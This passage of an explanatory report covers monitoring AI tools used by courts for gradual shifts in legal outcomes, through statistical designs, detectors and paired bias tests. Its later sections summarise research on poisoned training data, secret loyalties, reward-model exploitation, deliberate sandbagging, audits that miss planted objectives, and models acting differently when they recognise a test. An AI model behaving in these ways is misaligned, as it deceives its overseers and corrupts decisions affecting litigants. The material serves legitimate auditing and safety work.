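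The lack of studies does not show that outcomes have changed. Sargeant also thinks well-designed AI could help people whom the justice system now serves poorly.

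## How could a slow shift be measured in real decisions?

Courts already record who sued whom, which judge decided each case and who won. To find out whether an AI tool had changed the results, they would mainly need to add a record of when judges used the tool and a set of similar cases decided without it. Outcome monitoring uses this information to continuously measure the results of many real decisions, whereas ordinary quality checks look for errors in single documents.

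### What a monitor needs

Monitoring starts with a baseline, the record of how judges decided cases before the tool arrived. It should cover several years, because a single year can be unusual. Its end date is harder to choose. Judges in England and Wales got Copilot in April 2025, but anyone could use ChatGPT from late 2022, so results from 2024 may already include some AI-assisted decisions. In Pakistan, Mehmood and colleagues found that only about a quarter of judges were familiar with language models when the JudgeGPT experiment began. By the follow-up survey, more than half of the judges without JudgeGPT said they used AI for judicial work every week.

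Building a baseline also requires classifying old results. *Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (2026) describes a database of 440,000 published opinions of the US federal appeals courts from 1892 to 2025. A language model labelled each decision liberal or conservative and matched human coders 80% of the time. If it mislabels liberal and conservative decisions equally often, a real rise in conservative decisions from 40% to 42% would appear as a rise from 44% to 45.2%, making the measured shift 40% too small. The database could also show a shift that never happened, if the model misread AI-assisted opinions more often in one direction than it misread older ones.

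Measuring a slow shift also requires a log of which tool and version judges used in which case. Without one, even an appeals court may be unable to tell whether AI was used in a decision it reviews. Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas trial judge who uses AI for timelines, had told the Wall Street Journal that he used it on some aspects of a case about Texas election law. In a 2026 ruling on one of his election-law decisions, Judge Edith Jones of the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit mentioned the interview in a footnote and added, "Whether it was this case is uncertain", as quoted in JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*. US court guidance only encourages judges and staff to consider disclosing their use of AI, according to heise online's *AI Garbage Exposed in US Judgments*, so voluntary disclosure is unlikely to provide the missing records.

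The log could be short, listing for each case the tool, the model version, the task (such as research or drafting) and whether the judge saw the output before or after reaching a view. The software could fill in most of this. The log should also show when a tool was available but nobody used it. It would not need to include the AI memos, so judges could keep their deliberations confidential. Sealed copies of the memos would still help anyone who later had to explain a shift.

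Researchers then have to agree on outcome measures before they see any results. In landlord-tenant cases, they might choose who won, how much money the court awarded and whether the tenant had to leave. They also need a rule for partial wins. If they tested 20 unrelated measures, each with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, they would have a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" change even if the tool had no effect. Mehmood and colleagues registered their design in advance and adjusted their main results to account for testing several outcomes.

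None of these measures shows who should have won. As Sargeant points out, legal data rarely contains a correct answer to check a decision against.

### What each design can prove

The last requirement is a comparison group, which shows what would have happened without the tool. There are four main ways to get one:

| Design | Comparison | What it can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
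| Before and after | The same court's results in earlier and later years | That outcomes changed | Anything else that changed at the same time could be the cause |
| Staged rollout | Courts with the tool and courts still waiting for it | That the tool probably caused the change, especially if the order is random | The comparison ends when every court has the tool |
| Random assignment of cases | Cases with and without the tool, chosen by lottery | That the tool caused the difference | Judges may carry ideas from assisted cases into the others |
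| Blind second decisions | Two decisions on the same file, one without the tool | Which way the tool moves decisions on those files | People may decide differently when the result doesn't count |

The easiest method is to compare outcomes before and after a court adopts a tool, which the court can do years later from its own records. Suppose landlords won 40% of cases before and 44% afterwards. A new housing law or a change in the local economy could explain the whole difference.

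A staged rollout would help separate these causes. A state could randomly assign 60 courts to three groups of 20, with the first getting the tool in January, the second in July and the third the following January. If landlords' win rate rose from 40% to 44% in the first group but from 40% to 42% in the courts still waiting, the tool would account for about 2 points and statewide changes for the other 2. Random assignment matters because courts that volunteer to go first may differ from the rest. The study of Henry Manne's economics course used similar differences in timing, but the judges had chosen whether to attend and had some choice about when.

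Neither a staged rollout nor a randomised trial would measure all of a gradual shift. If AI-assisted rulings become precedents, judges without the tool will start to follow them too, so the difference between judges with and without the tool will understate its total effect. A state could keep a few courts without the tool for longer to see whether its direct effect was growing, but judges in those courts would still read the new precedents.

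Court software could randomly decide, as each case came in, whether the judge was allowed to use the AI tool for it. Researchers should compare cases by that assignment, even if some judges ignored it. Judges would probably ignore it mostly in unusual cases, so regrouping cases by actual use would skew the comparison. The method works less well for legal research than for summaries, because a judge who learns a legal test from an AI memo will still know it when deciding a later case without the tool.

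Blind second decisions suit work that officials do entirely on paper, such as many benefit claims. Suppose one official decides each of 1,000 claims with the tool, another decides the same claims without the tool or knowledge of the first result, and they disagree on 200. If the tool favored neither outcome and the officials were otherwise alike, about 100 disagreements would go each way. If the official with the tool refused 120 of those claims and granted 80, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the tool would have produced a net 40 extra refusals, raising the refusal rate by 4 percentage points. To check whether second deciders are simply more generous, the agency could also have both officials decide some claims without the tool.

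### Is it acceptable to randomise?

A randomized trial would let chance decide whether software helps the judge, and a tenant who lost might reasonably object to that. Many courts already assign judges at random, which can matter far more, as the asylum decisions in *Refugee Roulette* show. But they do so partly to stop the parties from picking a judge, which benefits the people in the case, while a trial of the software would mainly benefit people in later cases.

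The better defence of a trial is that, without one, everyone usually gets the untested tool. If nobody knows whether the tool is fair, a lottery exposes fewer people to it and produces evidence about it. That defence fails once there is good evidence that one group is worse off, so a trial needs a stopping rule written in advance.

Consent is harder to get because the parties did not choose to be in court, and a study that asked both sides for permission might lose most of its cases. If tenants refused more often than landlords, the remaining cases would not represent the rest. A court could tell everyone about the study and let either side opt out, but the result would then apply only to those who stayed in.

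Judges could object that ordering them at random to use or avoid an AI research tool interferes with their independence. Asking for volunteers avoids this, though volunteers may be keener on AI than their colleagues. Judges should also be free to depart from the random assignment when a case requires it, as long as they log the reason. Some legal systems might need a new court rule or statute before the experiment could begin, particularly where the law guarantees equal treatment. A court would have a weaker case for randomising the tool's use in decisions about prison or child custody than in decisions about small debts.

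Two of these designs avoid part of the problem. In a staged rollout, every court eventually gets the tool. Blind second decisions don't change the official result, but the agency would have to decide what to do when the second official would have granted a claim that the first refused. It could send clear legal errors for review and leave the first decision in place in close cases, provided it announced this beforehand.

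Courts have already allowed randomised trials. A Wisconsin trial randomised whether judges saw a defendant's risk score before deciding on bail. Mehmood and colleagues randomised judges with the cooperation of Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy and approval from ethics boards in Zurich and Karachi. They quote a 2025 United Nations General Assembly document, which argued that such studies, under judicial supervision, "could objectively demonstrate" how AI affects judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings. The document did not mention who wins, which a trial could also measure at little extra cost.

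### How many cases would it take?

A small shift is hard to distinguish from chance. The standard formula for comparing two groups gives *n*, the number of cases in each:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

Here *p1* and *p2* are the shares of cases that landlords win without and with the tool. The number 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 40% to 42%, the calculation is:

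1. (1.96 + 0.84)² = 7.84
2. 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.42 × 0.58 = 0.4836
3. (0.42 − 0.40)² = 0.0004
4. 7.84 × 0.4836 / 0.0004 = about 9,500 cases in each group

| Rise in landlords' win rate | Cases in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 40% to 50% | 385 |
| 40% to 45% | 1,530 |
| 40% to 42% | 9,500 |
| 40% to 41% | 37,800 |

Because the formula squares the difference, halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of cases. It therefore matters a great deal which cases researchers compare. In the invented landlord courts, the tool affected only close cases, and judges used it in only 60% of all cases. Suppose that landlords would otherwise have won half of every kind of case:

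| What researchers compare | Expected win rates | Cases in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Close cases with and without the tool | 50% and 60% | 385 |
| All cases with and without the tool | 50% and 53% | 4,350 |
| All cases in courts that have the tool (judges use it in 60%) and courts that don't | 50% and 51.8% | 12,100 |
| The same, but judges use the tool in only 20% of cases | 50% and 50.6% | 109,000 |

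A good log could therefore cut the required number of cases by more than half, and identifying the close cases in advance would reduce it further. A lawyer who did not know which files the tool would handle could read each one and mark it as close or clear before the judge decided. The lawyer has to do this before the AI writes a memo, because a one-sided memo can make a close case look clear.

Blind second decisions also need fewer files, because both decisions concern the same facts. If two officials normally disagree on 20% of files, detecting a shift of 2 percentage points would take about 3,900 files. But a second official would have to decide every one of them, which for most courts would be more work than collecting 19,000 existing results.

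### Why the number of judges matters

The formula assumes that cases are independent, but cases before the same judge tend to end similarly. If a lottery happened to give the tool to several landlord-friendly judges, landlords would win more often in that group even if the tool had no effect. One hundred cases from one judge therefore provide much less information than one case from each of 100 judges.

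Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation between cases decided by the same judge, where 0 means that judges don't differ and 1 means that each judge always reaches the same result. They multiply the required number of cases by:

1 + (cases per judge − 1) × correlation

With 100 cases per judge and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95. Detecting a rise from 40% to 42% would then take about 56,400 cases in each group instead of 9,500, which means 564 judges with the tool and 564 without. Collecting more cases from each judge hardly helps. With 1,000 cases each, the study would still need 483 judges per group.

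This is one reason why, as Mehmood and colleagues write, experiments are rarely large enough to detect effects on what courts produce. Even if their own experiment had collected the results of 1,060 cases from each of the 1,197 judges with JudgeGPT and training, and from each of the 182 without access, it could reliably have detected only shifts of about 2.5 percentage points or more, assuming the same correlation and a 40% starting rate. Splitting all 1,559 judges into two equal groups would have lowered this threshold to about 1.6 points. AI use among the judges without JudgeGPT would have made any effect harder to find, though data on how each judge decided before the experiment would have helped.

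Randomising which cases get the tool within each judge's docket largely removes the effect of differences between judges. If the same judge decides 50 cases with the tool and 50 without, a preference for landlords raises the landlords' win rate in both halves and cancels out of the comparison. About 190 judges with 100 cases each could then be enough, instead of 1,128. The study would need somewhat more judges if their reactions to the tool varied widely. It would also miss part of the effect if judges carried ideas from assisted cases into unassisted ones.

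### One court or a whole country?

A single court usually decides too few cases to detect a small shift. If a court decides 2,000 landlord-tenant disputes a year and compares the year before a tool arrived with the year after, it could reliably detect only a change of about 4.3 percentage points or more. To detect a change of 2 points, it would need nearly five years of cases from before the tool arrived and nearly five from after, and the vendor would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

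Fifty courts of this size decide 100,000 cases a year. If nothing else had changed, researchers who pooled those cases could detect a change of about 0.6 points in the same comparison, even though no judge or court administrator would have seen anything unusual in their own court.

National data for this kind of work exist for US federal courts. *Pro Se Automation*, another version of Shah and Levy's study of people without lawyers, used a database that records how each federal civil case ended and how long it took. It added 46 million docket entries to show what happened during the cases. A researcher could use the same records to follow outcomes by court and type of case, but would still need to know which judges had used which tools.

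A bad comparison is misleading however many cases it includes. With millions of cases, even a tiny effect of a new statute would be statistically significant, and a careless analyst could attribute it to AI. National averages can also hide opposite changes, such as a shift towards landlords in one state and towards tenants in another. A national monitor should therefore report results by region, case type and tool as well as in total.

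### A running chart

A court can use a cumulative-sum chart to check its results every month. A single comparison after five years would leave a harmful tool in use for too long. The chart adds up small differences from the baseline, so several slightly high months in a row can trigger an alarm even if no single month looks unusual. Factories have used these charts since the 1950s to detect when a machine drifts slightly out of adjustment, and hospitals use them to track death rates after surgery.

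Suppose a large court decides 600 disputes a month and landlords normally win 40%, or 240. Chance typically moves the monthly number by about 12 up or down. A rise of 2 percentage points would also add 12 wins, so nobody could recognise it from one month's figures. To detect such a rise, the court subtracts 246 (the expected 240 plus half the 12-win rise) from each month's wins. It adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero, and investigates if the total passes 48.

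In this invented run, the tool arrives at the start of month 4:

| Month | Landlord wins | Wins minus 246 | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 243 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 251 | +5 | 5 |
| 3 | 234 | −12 | 0 |
| 4 | 255 | +9 | 9 |
| 5 | 249 | +3 | 12 |
| 6 | 262 | +16 | 28 |
| 7 | 244 | −2 | 26 |
| 8 | 257 | +11 | 37 |
| 9 | 250 | +4 | 41 |
| 10 | 259 | +13 | 54 (alarm) |

The alarm comes in the tool's seventh month. With a limit of 36, it would have come in the fifth, but a lower limit also produces more false alarms. Approximate averages for this court are:

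| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Delay for a 2-point shift | Delay for a 1-point shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 3 years | 4 months | 10 months |
| 36 | 10 years | 6 months | 17 months |
| 48 | 28 years | 8 months | 27 months |
| 60 | 78 years | 10 months | 38 months |

A chart with a limit of 36 would raise about one false alarm in ten years. If 50 courts each ran one, there would be a false alarm about every two and a half months, and people might soon stop taking the alarms seriously. A national body could set higher limits for single courts and run a separate chart on the combined results. Each court would also need a second chart to detect falls in landlords' win rate, which would double the number of false alarms.

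The chart needs an accurate baseline. If landlords had actually been winning 41% of cases all along, the chart would eventually signal a shift that hadn't happened. A baseline drawn from one year, or 7,200 cases, could easily be off by 0.6 percentage points by chance. Monthly results also vary more than the simple calculation assumes because different judges sit in different months, so the court should base the chart's limits on the variation in its own past results.

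### What else could move the numbers?

An alarm shows that outcomes have changed, but not whether the AI tool caused the change. Of the other possible causes, a new statute or major appellate ruling is the easiest to check, because its date is public and it normally affects courts with and without the tool.

The mix of cases may have changed. In US federal civil courts, the share of cases with a self-represented party rose from about 11% to 16.8%. Suppose that plaintiffs win 10% of those cases and 40% of the others. Their overall win rate would then fall from 36.7% to 35.0%, even if no judge treated anyone differently. That 1.7-point drop is almost as large as the shift in the landlord example. Researchers can correct for the change in mix by comparing cases of the same kind. But AI may have caused part of the rise in self-representation by helping people to sue, so researchers would also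 need to separate the effect of litigants' AI from that of judges' AI.

Settlements can hide a shift in how judges decide. For example, judges might rule on 400 disputes between landlords and tenants a year, with landlords winning 200. An AI tool then makes judges slightly more favourable to landlords, lawyers notice, and the tenants in the 80 weakest cases accept poor settlements rather than wait for a ruling. Landlords win 160 of the remaining 320 cases, so their win rate is still 50%, but tenants as a group are worse off. Researchers should therefore follow every case from filing to its end and record settlement amounts where possible. Many settlements are confidential, so they may have to rely on indirect signs, such as how often tenants drop their claims.

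If new judges arrive at about the same time as an AI tool, changes in rulings caused by turnover can look like an effect of the tool. Researchers can check for this by repeating the analysis with only the judges who served throughout the study period. They would then have fewer cases to analyze and would learn nothing about new judges, who may rely on AI the most.

Model updates can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real effect in the average. If one version of a tool favoured tenants by 2 points for a year and its replacement favoured landlords by 2 points the next year, the two-year average would show no change. The version number in the log lets researchers treat each update as a new starting date. Each version may then have too few cases in any one court, which is another reason to combine data from many courts.

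### Can AI-written text show where AI was used?

Without a log, researchers can look for signs of AI in what courts and governments publish. In *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026) tried this with 3,068 public documents from six Chinese and four US sources. They ran each document through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates how much of a text AI wrote. In 2021, before ChatGPT, the estimates were close to zero for every source. By 2026, four of the ten sources showed statistically significant signs of AI-assisted writing.

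On average, the detector attributed 7% of the text in the Chinese documents from 2026 to AI, and 5% in the American ones. The plausible ranges are wide (2% to 12% and 1% to 11%), partly because the researchers stopped collecting documents in April. Among the sources they highlight, China's internet regulator had the highest estimate, at 13%. The estimate for the US Army journal *Military Review* was 10%. The detector found no sign of AI in the Federal Register, where US agencies publish their rules, or in the White House science office's documents, although there were only five of the latter from 2026.

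The result for the Federal Register is interesting because several agencies have tested AI for writing rules. The agencies may have used it little, lawyers may have rewritten the drafts, or the detector may work poorly on regulations. It isn't possible to tell from the study which explanation is right. The sample also included no courts. Pangram's maker paid for part of the research, although Atkinson and O'Bryan cite independent evaluations that rated the detector the best on the market.

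These estimates measure the use of AI, not its effect. One document that the detector attributed entirely to AI was a commentary praising a Chinese plan to help foreign visitors use digital services. Eleven government departments had already issued the plan, so AI could have written the whole commentary without changing the policy. A judge could also change their mind after reading a one-sided AI summary, then write the whole opinion personally, leaving no AI text for a detector to find. Atkinson and O'Bryan suggest checking a fixed set of sources every month and using any increase in estimated AI use to decide where to look more closely, for example with interviews or searches of purchasing records.

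Detectors also make mistakes in both directions, so the share of documents they flag is not the share that AI helped to write. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) corrected for this when it estimated that about one in four web pages had AI-generated text in August 2026. Without the correction, the detector suggested a substantial amount of AI text even before language models were widely available. The simplest form of the correction is:

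true share = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-assisted court opinions, wrongly flags 2% of the others, and flags 50 opinions out of 1,000. The true share is (0.05 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), or about 3.8%. So about 38 opinions involved AI, and the detector caught about 31 of them, while the other 19 it flagged did not involve AI. The estimate would be useful for the whole group, but an accusation against the judge behind any one flagged opinion would have about a 38% chance of being wrong.

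Nobody knows these error rates well for court opinions. Stanford HAI explains that legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and many stock phrases, which give a detector less evidence, and that commercial detectors may not have been trained on legal texts. Paraphrasing can also defeat detectors. Georgetown Law cites a test in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. The Stanford researchers told KQED that detection will get harder as developers train models to imitate human style. An opinion might also contain AI text only because the judge quoted a lawyer's AI-written brief.

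A detector therefore could not have settled the Fifth Circuit's uncertainty about Rodriguez. An opinion can score low even if the judge used AI for research or a timeline, and a high score would not have shown that Rodriguez used AI to decide. Legal Tech Monitor's *In Opinion Footnote 5th Circuit Calls Out Trial Judges AI Use* (2026) reports that Jones also warned against the public perceiving that judges "outsource our judgment to AI tools". The published opinion alone can neither confirm nor dispel that concern.

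The firmest evidence of AI use in individual rulings has come from the judges themselves. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025), Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi confirmed that an intern and a law clerk had used generative AI in rulings that contained invented citations. They did so after withdrawing the rulings and receiving letters from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Nobody would have had a reason to ask about an AI-assisted ruling without such errors.

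## Can tests of the tool itself reveal a lean?

A court can test an AI tool for a lean without waiting for real rulings or knowing which judges use it. An auditor gives the tool prepared case files, changes one thing at a time and compares the answers. These tests measure only the tool, so the court would still need to monitor outcomes to learn whether judges follow it.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the two files differ in one legally irrelevant detail. Suppose a state's law treats all landlords alike, whether they are companies or individuals. An auditor takes 1,000 close disputes and writes two versions of each, one with a company as the landlord and one with an individual. The tool then picks a winner in every version:

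| | Individual landlord wins | Individual landlord loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Company landlord wins** | 455 | 65 |
| **Company landlord loses** | 35 | 445 |

The answer changed in 100 of the 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 10%. That alone does not show a lean, because language models sometimes change their answers for no apparent reason. So the auditor also runs 1,000 control pairs, in which one company's name replaces another's. If the answer changes in 80 of those, most of the original 100 flips were probably noise.

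The direction of the flips is more informative. The company did better in 65 of them and the individual in 35. If each flip were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would occur less than once in 250 tests. The tool's lean towards companies is (65 − 35) / 1,000, or 3 percentage points.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), a test of AI triage for hospital emergency departments, included a similar control, with pairs that swapped one Black woman's first name for another. If such a swap changes the answer, the cause cannot be the patient's race or sex.

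Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, gave 11 models invented cases from ten fields, including criminal sentencing and lending, and made three kinds of change:

| What they changed | Example | Average flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name or other sign of identity | "James Smith" becomes "Jamal Washington" | 2.2% |
| Credentials | A Harvard study becomes a community college study | 5.8% |
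| Wording | "95% survived" becomes "5% died" | 5.0% |

Trivial edits, such as a changed comma or a synonym, changed the answer in about 5% of control pairs. Name swaps therefore had no detectable effect on average, while credential swaps had a large effect in some fields. They changed 22.6% of answers in finance and 2.8% in criminal justice. But a judge may reasonably give more weight to a better-qualified expert, so an auditor has to decide which swaps the law treats as neutral.

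These results are too coarse to justify using a tool in court. Each model was tested on only ten pairs for each field and type of change. Basu and Chakraborty write that 50 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting a flip rate of 10% or more, but the test they describe would detect a true rate of 10% only about 38% of the time. Their main measure also ignores direction. A tool that flipped in 3% of pairs, always in favour of companies, would fall below their 5% noise level but still have a lean of 3 points.

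Sentence lengths can reveal smaller effects than yes-or-no answers. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built 177,100 versions of case facts from 1,100 Chinese court documents and had 16 models decide them. They changed details such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, and procedural details such as whether the court broadcast the trial online. They left out cases in which a detail could legally matter, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

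Hu and colleagues separately measured how often changing a detail altered a model's answer (inconsistency) and whether the change pushed sentences in one direction (bias). They found both in every model, and the bias was strongest for demographic details. The less consistent models tended to be less biased, so a court that chose the most consistent tool would not necessarily get the fairest one. The finding of bias seems to contradict Basu and Chakraborty, but a model could add two months to a sentence because of a defendant's ethnicity without changing a yes-or-no decision. The two studies also tested different models and legal systems.

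A paired test can find a lean only if the auditor thinks to change the right detail. For example, a tool that favours every landlord would pass a test that changes only whether a party is a company or an individual. In a dispute between two neighbours, an auditor could swap the parties' roles to see whether the tool favours whoever sues. Swapping a landlord and a tenant would change their legal rights, so the auditor has to compare the tool's answers with judges' decisions on the same files instead.

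The auditor should also run each file through the tool several times and ask the question in opposite ways, such as "Should the landlord win?" and "Should the tenant win?" If the tool answers yes to both, its answers probably follow the wording of the question. If judges always ask from the side they already favour, such a tool would reinforce their first impressions rather than favour landlords or tenants in general.

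Running the same files through several vendors' products can show which tools lean and whether they lean the same way. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests, overall flip rates ranged from 1.1% for GLM-5 to 7.7% for Qwen3-32B. Smaller gaps may be due to chance, such as the one between Claude Opus 4.6, which flipped in about 4 of 300 pairs, and GPT-5.2, which flipped in 11.

### How a tool can pass every document check

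Most courts and agencies that check AI summaries ask whether each statement is true. A summary can pass that check and still leave out more of one side's case than the other's. To test for this, lawyers could take 200 files and mark the five most important facts for each side before anyone runs the tool. The auditor then counts how many of those facts appear in the summaries:

| | Marked facts | Facts in the summaries | Average per summary |
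| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landlords | 1,000 | 820 | 4.1 of 5 |
| Tenants | 1,000 | 760 | 3.8 of 5 |

Every summary might be accurate and every omission reasonable, since a summary has to leave something out. A judge who checked one summary against its file would typically find about one missing fact on each side. Someone would have to count the omissions across all the summaries to see that they left out 60 more facts on the tenants' side than on the landlords'.

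The count does not show whether the missing facts would have changed any rulings. The auditor could add one decisive fact to a file, such as a letter in which the landlord admits knowing about a leak, and see whether the summary mentions it. Repeating this with equally important facts for both sides would show which side's evidence the tool is more likely to omit. The facts should appear in similar places in the files, because the tool may miss facts in some parts of a long file regardless of which side they help.

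### Rerunning the same cases before each update

Software companies routinely rerun a fixed set of tests before releasing a new version, a practice called regression testing. A court could do the same with 1,000 close cases. If the old model favoured landlords in 500 and the new one in 540, the update would add a lean of 4 percentage points toward landlords. The court could delay the update, ask the vendor to explain the change or warn its judges. It should also run the old version twice to measure how much the results vary by chance.

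Real files make better tests than invented ones. When Basu and Chakraborty built cases from real criminal records, GPT-5.2's flip rates were higher than the average for their invented cases. But the court should avoid famous decisions, because the model may have learned the outcomes during training. A vendor that knows the files could tune its product to them, so the court should also replace some of them every year and forbid the vendor to keep any.

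Attempts to remove a lean need to be tested in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty had models extract the relevant facts from each case, then used fixed rules to decide it. This reduced flips for seven of nine models but raised GPT-5.2's flip rate from 3.7% to 6.2%, probably because that model extracted facts inconsistently. A court that adopted this fix without retesting its own model could make the problem worse.

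### Could someone introduce a lean on purpose?

A lean can arise by accident, but several kinds of people would have reasons to create one. In *AI Integrity*, which examines how attackers might secretly change an AI model, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) regard broad political bias as the least worrying kind of tampering, because evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. That seems right for a model that praises a foreign government, but it is much less reassuring for a tool that reads repair clauses slightly in landlords' favour, because hardly anyone would consider repair clauses a sensitive topic.

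The vendor has the most direct control over the tool and could favour its own interests, for example by slanting the tool's answers slightly against AI regulation when legislators ask about a bill. Banerjee and Aarne worry particularly about senior executives, who can often override security controls and justify unusual access.

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider a far more extreme case, in which a company head gives AI systems a secret loyalty, so that they covertly serve one person or group while appearing to work normally. They worry about people seizing power with AI that can replace soldiers and officials, and a lean in a legal research tool would fall far short of that. But a leader who wanted to weaken constitutional limits would benefit from AI that helped interpret them.

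A government customer can also shape a tool, as HUD did when it wrote instructions that made deletion the default. A secret loyalty inside a model would leave no written instructions to examine, although a government could keep its instructions secret too.

Outsiders could plant material for a model to learn from. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. They also describe a security researcher who placed text in public code collections in 2025 and later used it to get around DeepSeek R1's safety limits. Both cases involved behaviour that appears in response to a particular trigger, and such behaviour is easier to plant than a general preference for one kind of litigant. Outsiders also can't be sure that a developer will use the material they plant on the public internet.

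An easier target would be the sources a tool searches to answer a question. The Irish Wikipedia experiment used honest articles, and they still appeared to influence High Court citations. A company with thousands of similar lawsuits could publish one-sided explanations of the law and hope that chatbots retrieve them. Tools that search only a legal publisher's database would be better protected.

Some traits can pass from one model to another through training data that looks harmless. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites earlier research on this effect. Banerjee and Aarne describe a later experiment in which an AI checker missed the harmful examples even when told exactly what to look for. A vendor that trained a legal tool on another company's model might therefore copy a lean without knowing it, and reading the training data might not reveal the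 lean.

Finally, a model might develop aims of its own during training and try to pass them on to its successor. In June 2026 Banerjee and Aarne thought that models probably could not do this yet but might be able to soon. A model with such aims would have an obvious reason to influence laws about AI, but little reason to influence laws about landlords. None of this research describes a model shifting legal outcomes for its own purposes, so this is the most speculative of the four possibilities for now.

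### Political neutrality in US government contracts

The US government has tried to prevent one kind of lean through its contracts. Following an order by President Trump, the White House budget director told agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The requirement covers executive agencies, so it does not apply to tools that judges or members of Congress buy.

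Supporters of neutrality requirements for government AI purchases want reliable tools without a hidden social agenda. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* also mentions concern that models could undermine Republican and conservative causes. That concern is reasonable to test, because an official who asks for a neutral summary should not get an argument for one party. Banerjee and Aarne also recommend neutrality requirements, but they warn that people disagree about what counts as neutral and that official assessments could easily become politicised.

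The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, has since softened the wording. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The government may run automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend a model at any time. GSA made the clause mandatory for new contracts from 19 October 2026. Four days later, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon had issued guidance supporting the same two principles.

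Critics welcomed the softer wording but still objected to some of what remained. In Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, agrees that the government should test models for bias. But she objects that nobody knows exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means, so officials could apply the label to views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to put political pressure on a vendor, though less easily than under earlier drafts.

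The critics worry about how the clause would work in practice. The EPA chatbot contradicted the agency's head when it described climate change as dangerous. An official could call that answer ideological, while a scientist could defend it as the accuracy the clause requires. If the vendor changed the model to keep its contract, the rule against bias would have made the model biased.

Vought's memo suggests testing models with pairs of prompts on political topics. A model could pass by treating both political parties equally and still favour employers over workers whenever a contract was ambiguous. These tests are useful, but they cover only a small part of what could shift legal outcomes.

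### Can auditors find a planted objective?

Researchers have planted hidden objectives in models to test whether auditors can find them. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, the model exploited flaws in the system that had scored its answers during training, and its makers had trained it not to reveal this. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data, and that the team without them failed. A court renting a commercial model would be in roughly the same position as that team, because it would not have the training data.

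Auditors did worse in a harder exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes five models, two of which deliberately did badly on some tests. The auditors had 160 person-hours and could question the models and examine some of their internal activity. They classified only one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models further, they got two right.

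The other team had given the honest models odd habits, such as double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A tool that leans by accident would not come with such decoys. Hidden underperformance is also different from favouring one side, and five models are too few for a reliable success rate. The false accusations are still a warning for courts, because an auditor who looks for suspicious behaviour will probably find some in a harmless tool.

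Sheshadri and colleagues used far more models, planting one of 14 behaviours in each of 56 models and having an AI auditor investigate every model repeatedly. The auditor identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. An attempt counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right, so a success did not necessarily mean the auditor had reached a firm conclusion. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and a stronger one might do better.

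One of the planted behaviours was scepticism towards AI regulation when discussing specific legislation. In one group of models, the auditor found it in only 1 of 16 attempts using chat, but in 15 of 16 with the best tools. Much of the difficulty was in thinking of the right question, because someone who already suspected this lean could have tested for it by comparing the model's comments on AI bills with its comments on similar bills about other industries.

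Lamerton and Roger found something similar in models that were secretly loyal to a politician in narrow circumstances. Auditors testing the models from the outside rarely detected the loyalty if they didn't know whom it favoured, and usually missed it even if they did. Checking the training data did identify harmful examples.

A narrow secret loyalty is hard to find, but it also has a limited effect on overall outcomes. Suppose a tool favours one property company, which appears in 500 of a state's 100,000 landlord-tenant cases. A random test set of 1,000 files would contain about five of the company's cases, far too few to reveal the lean. Even if the company won all 500, the state's overall figures would change by less than half a percentage point. A lean that affected thousands of cases would appear much more often in the test set. Ordinary paired tests therefore have a better chance of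 catching a broad gradual shift than these audits had of finding a well-hidden loyalty.

### Do models behave differently when they recognise a test?

Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that advanced models can detect signs that they are being evaluated and sometimes behave differently when they do. A vendor could also deliberately design a tool to behave differently during tests, as Volkswagen did with cars that reduced their emissions during official tests. A tool might then treat landlords and tenants equally in an obvious bias test but favour landlords in real cases.

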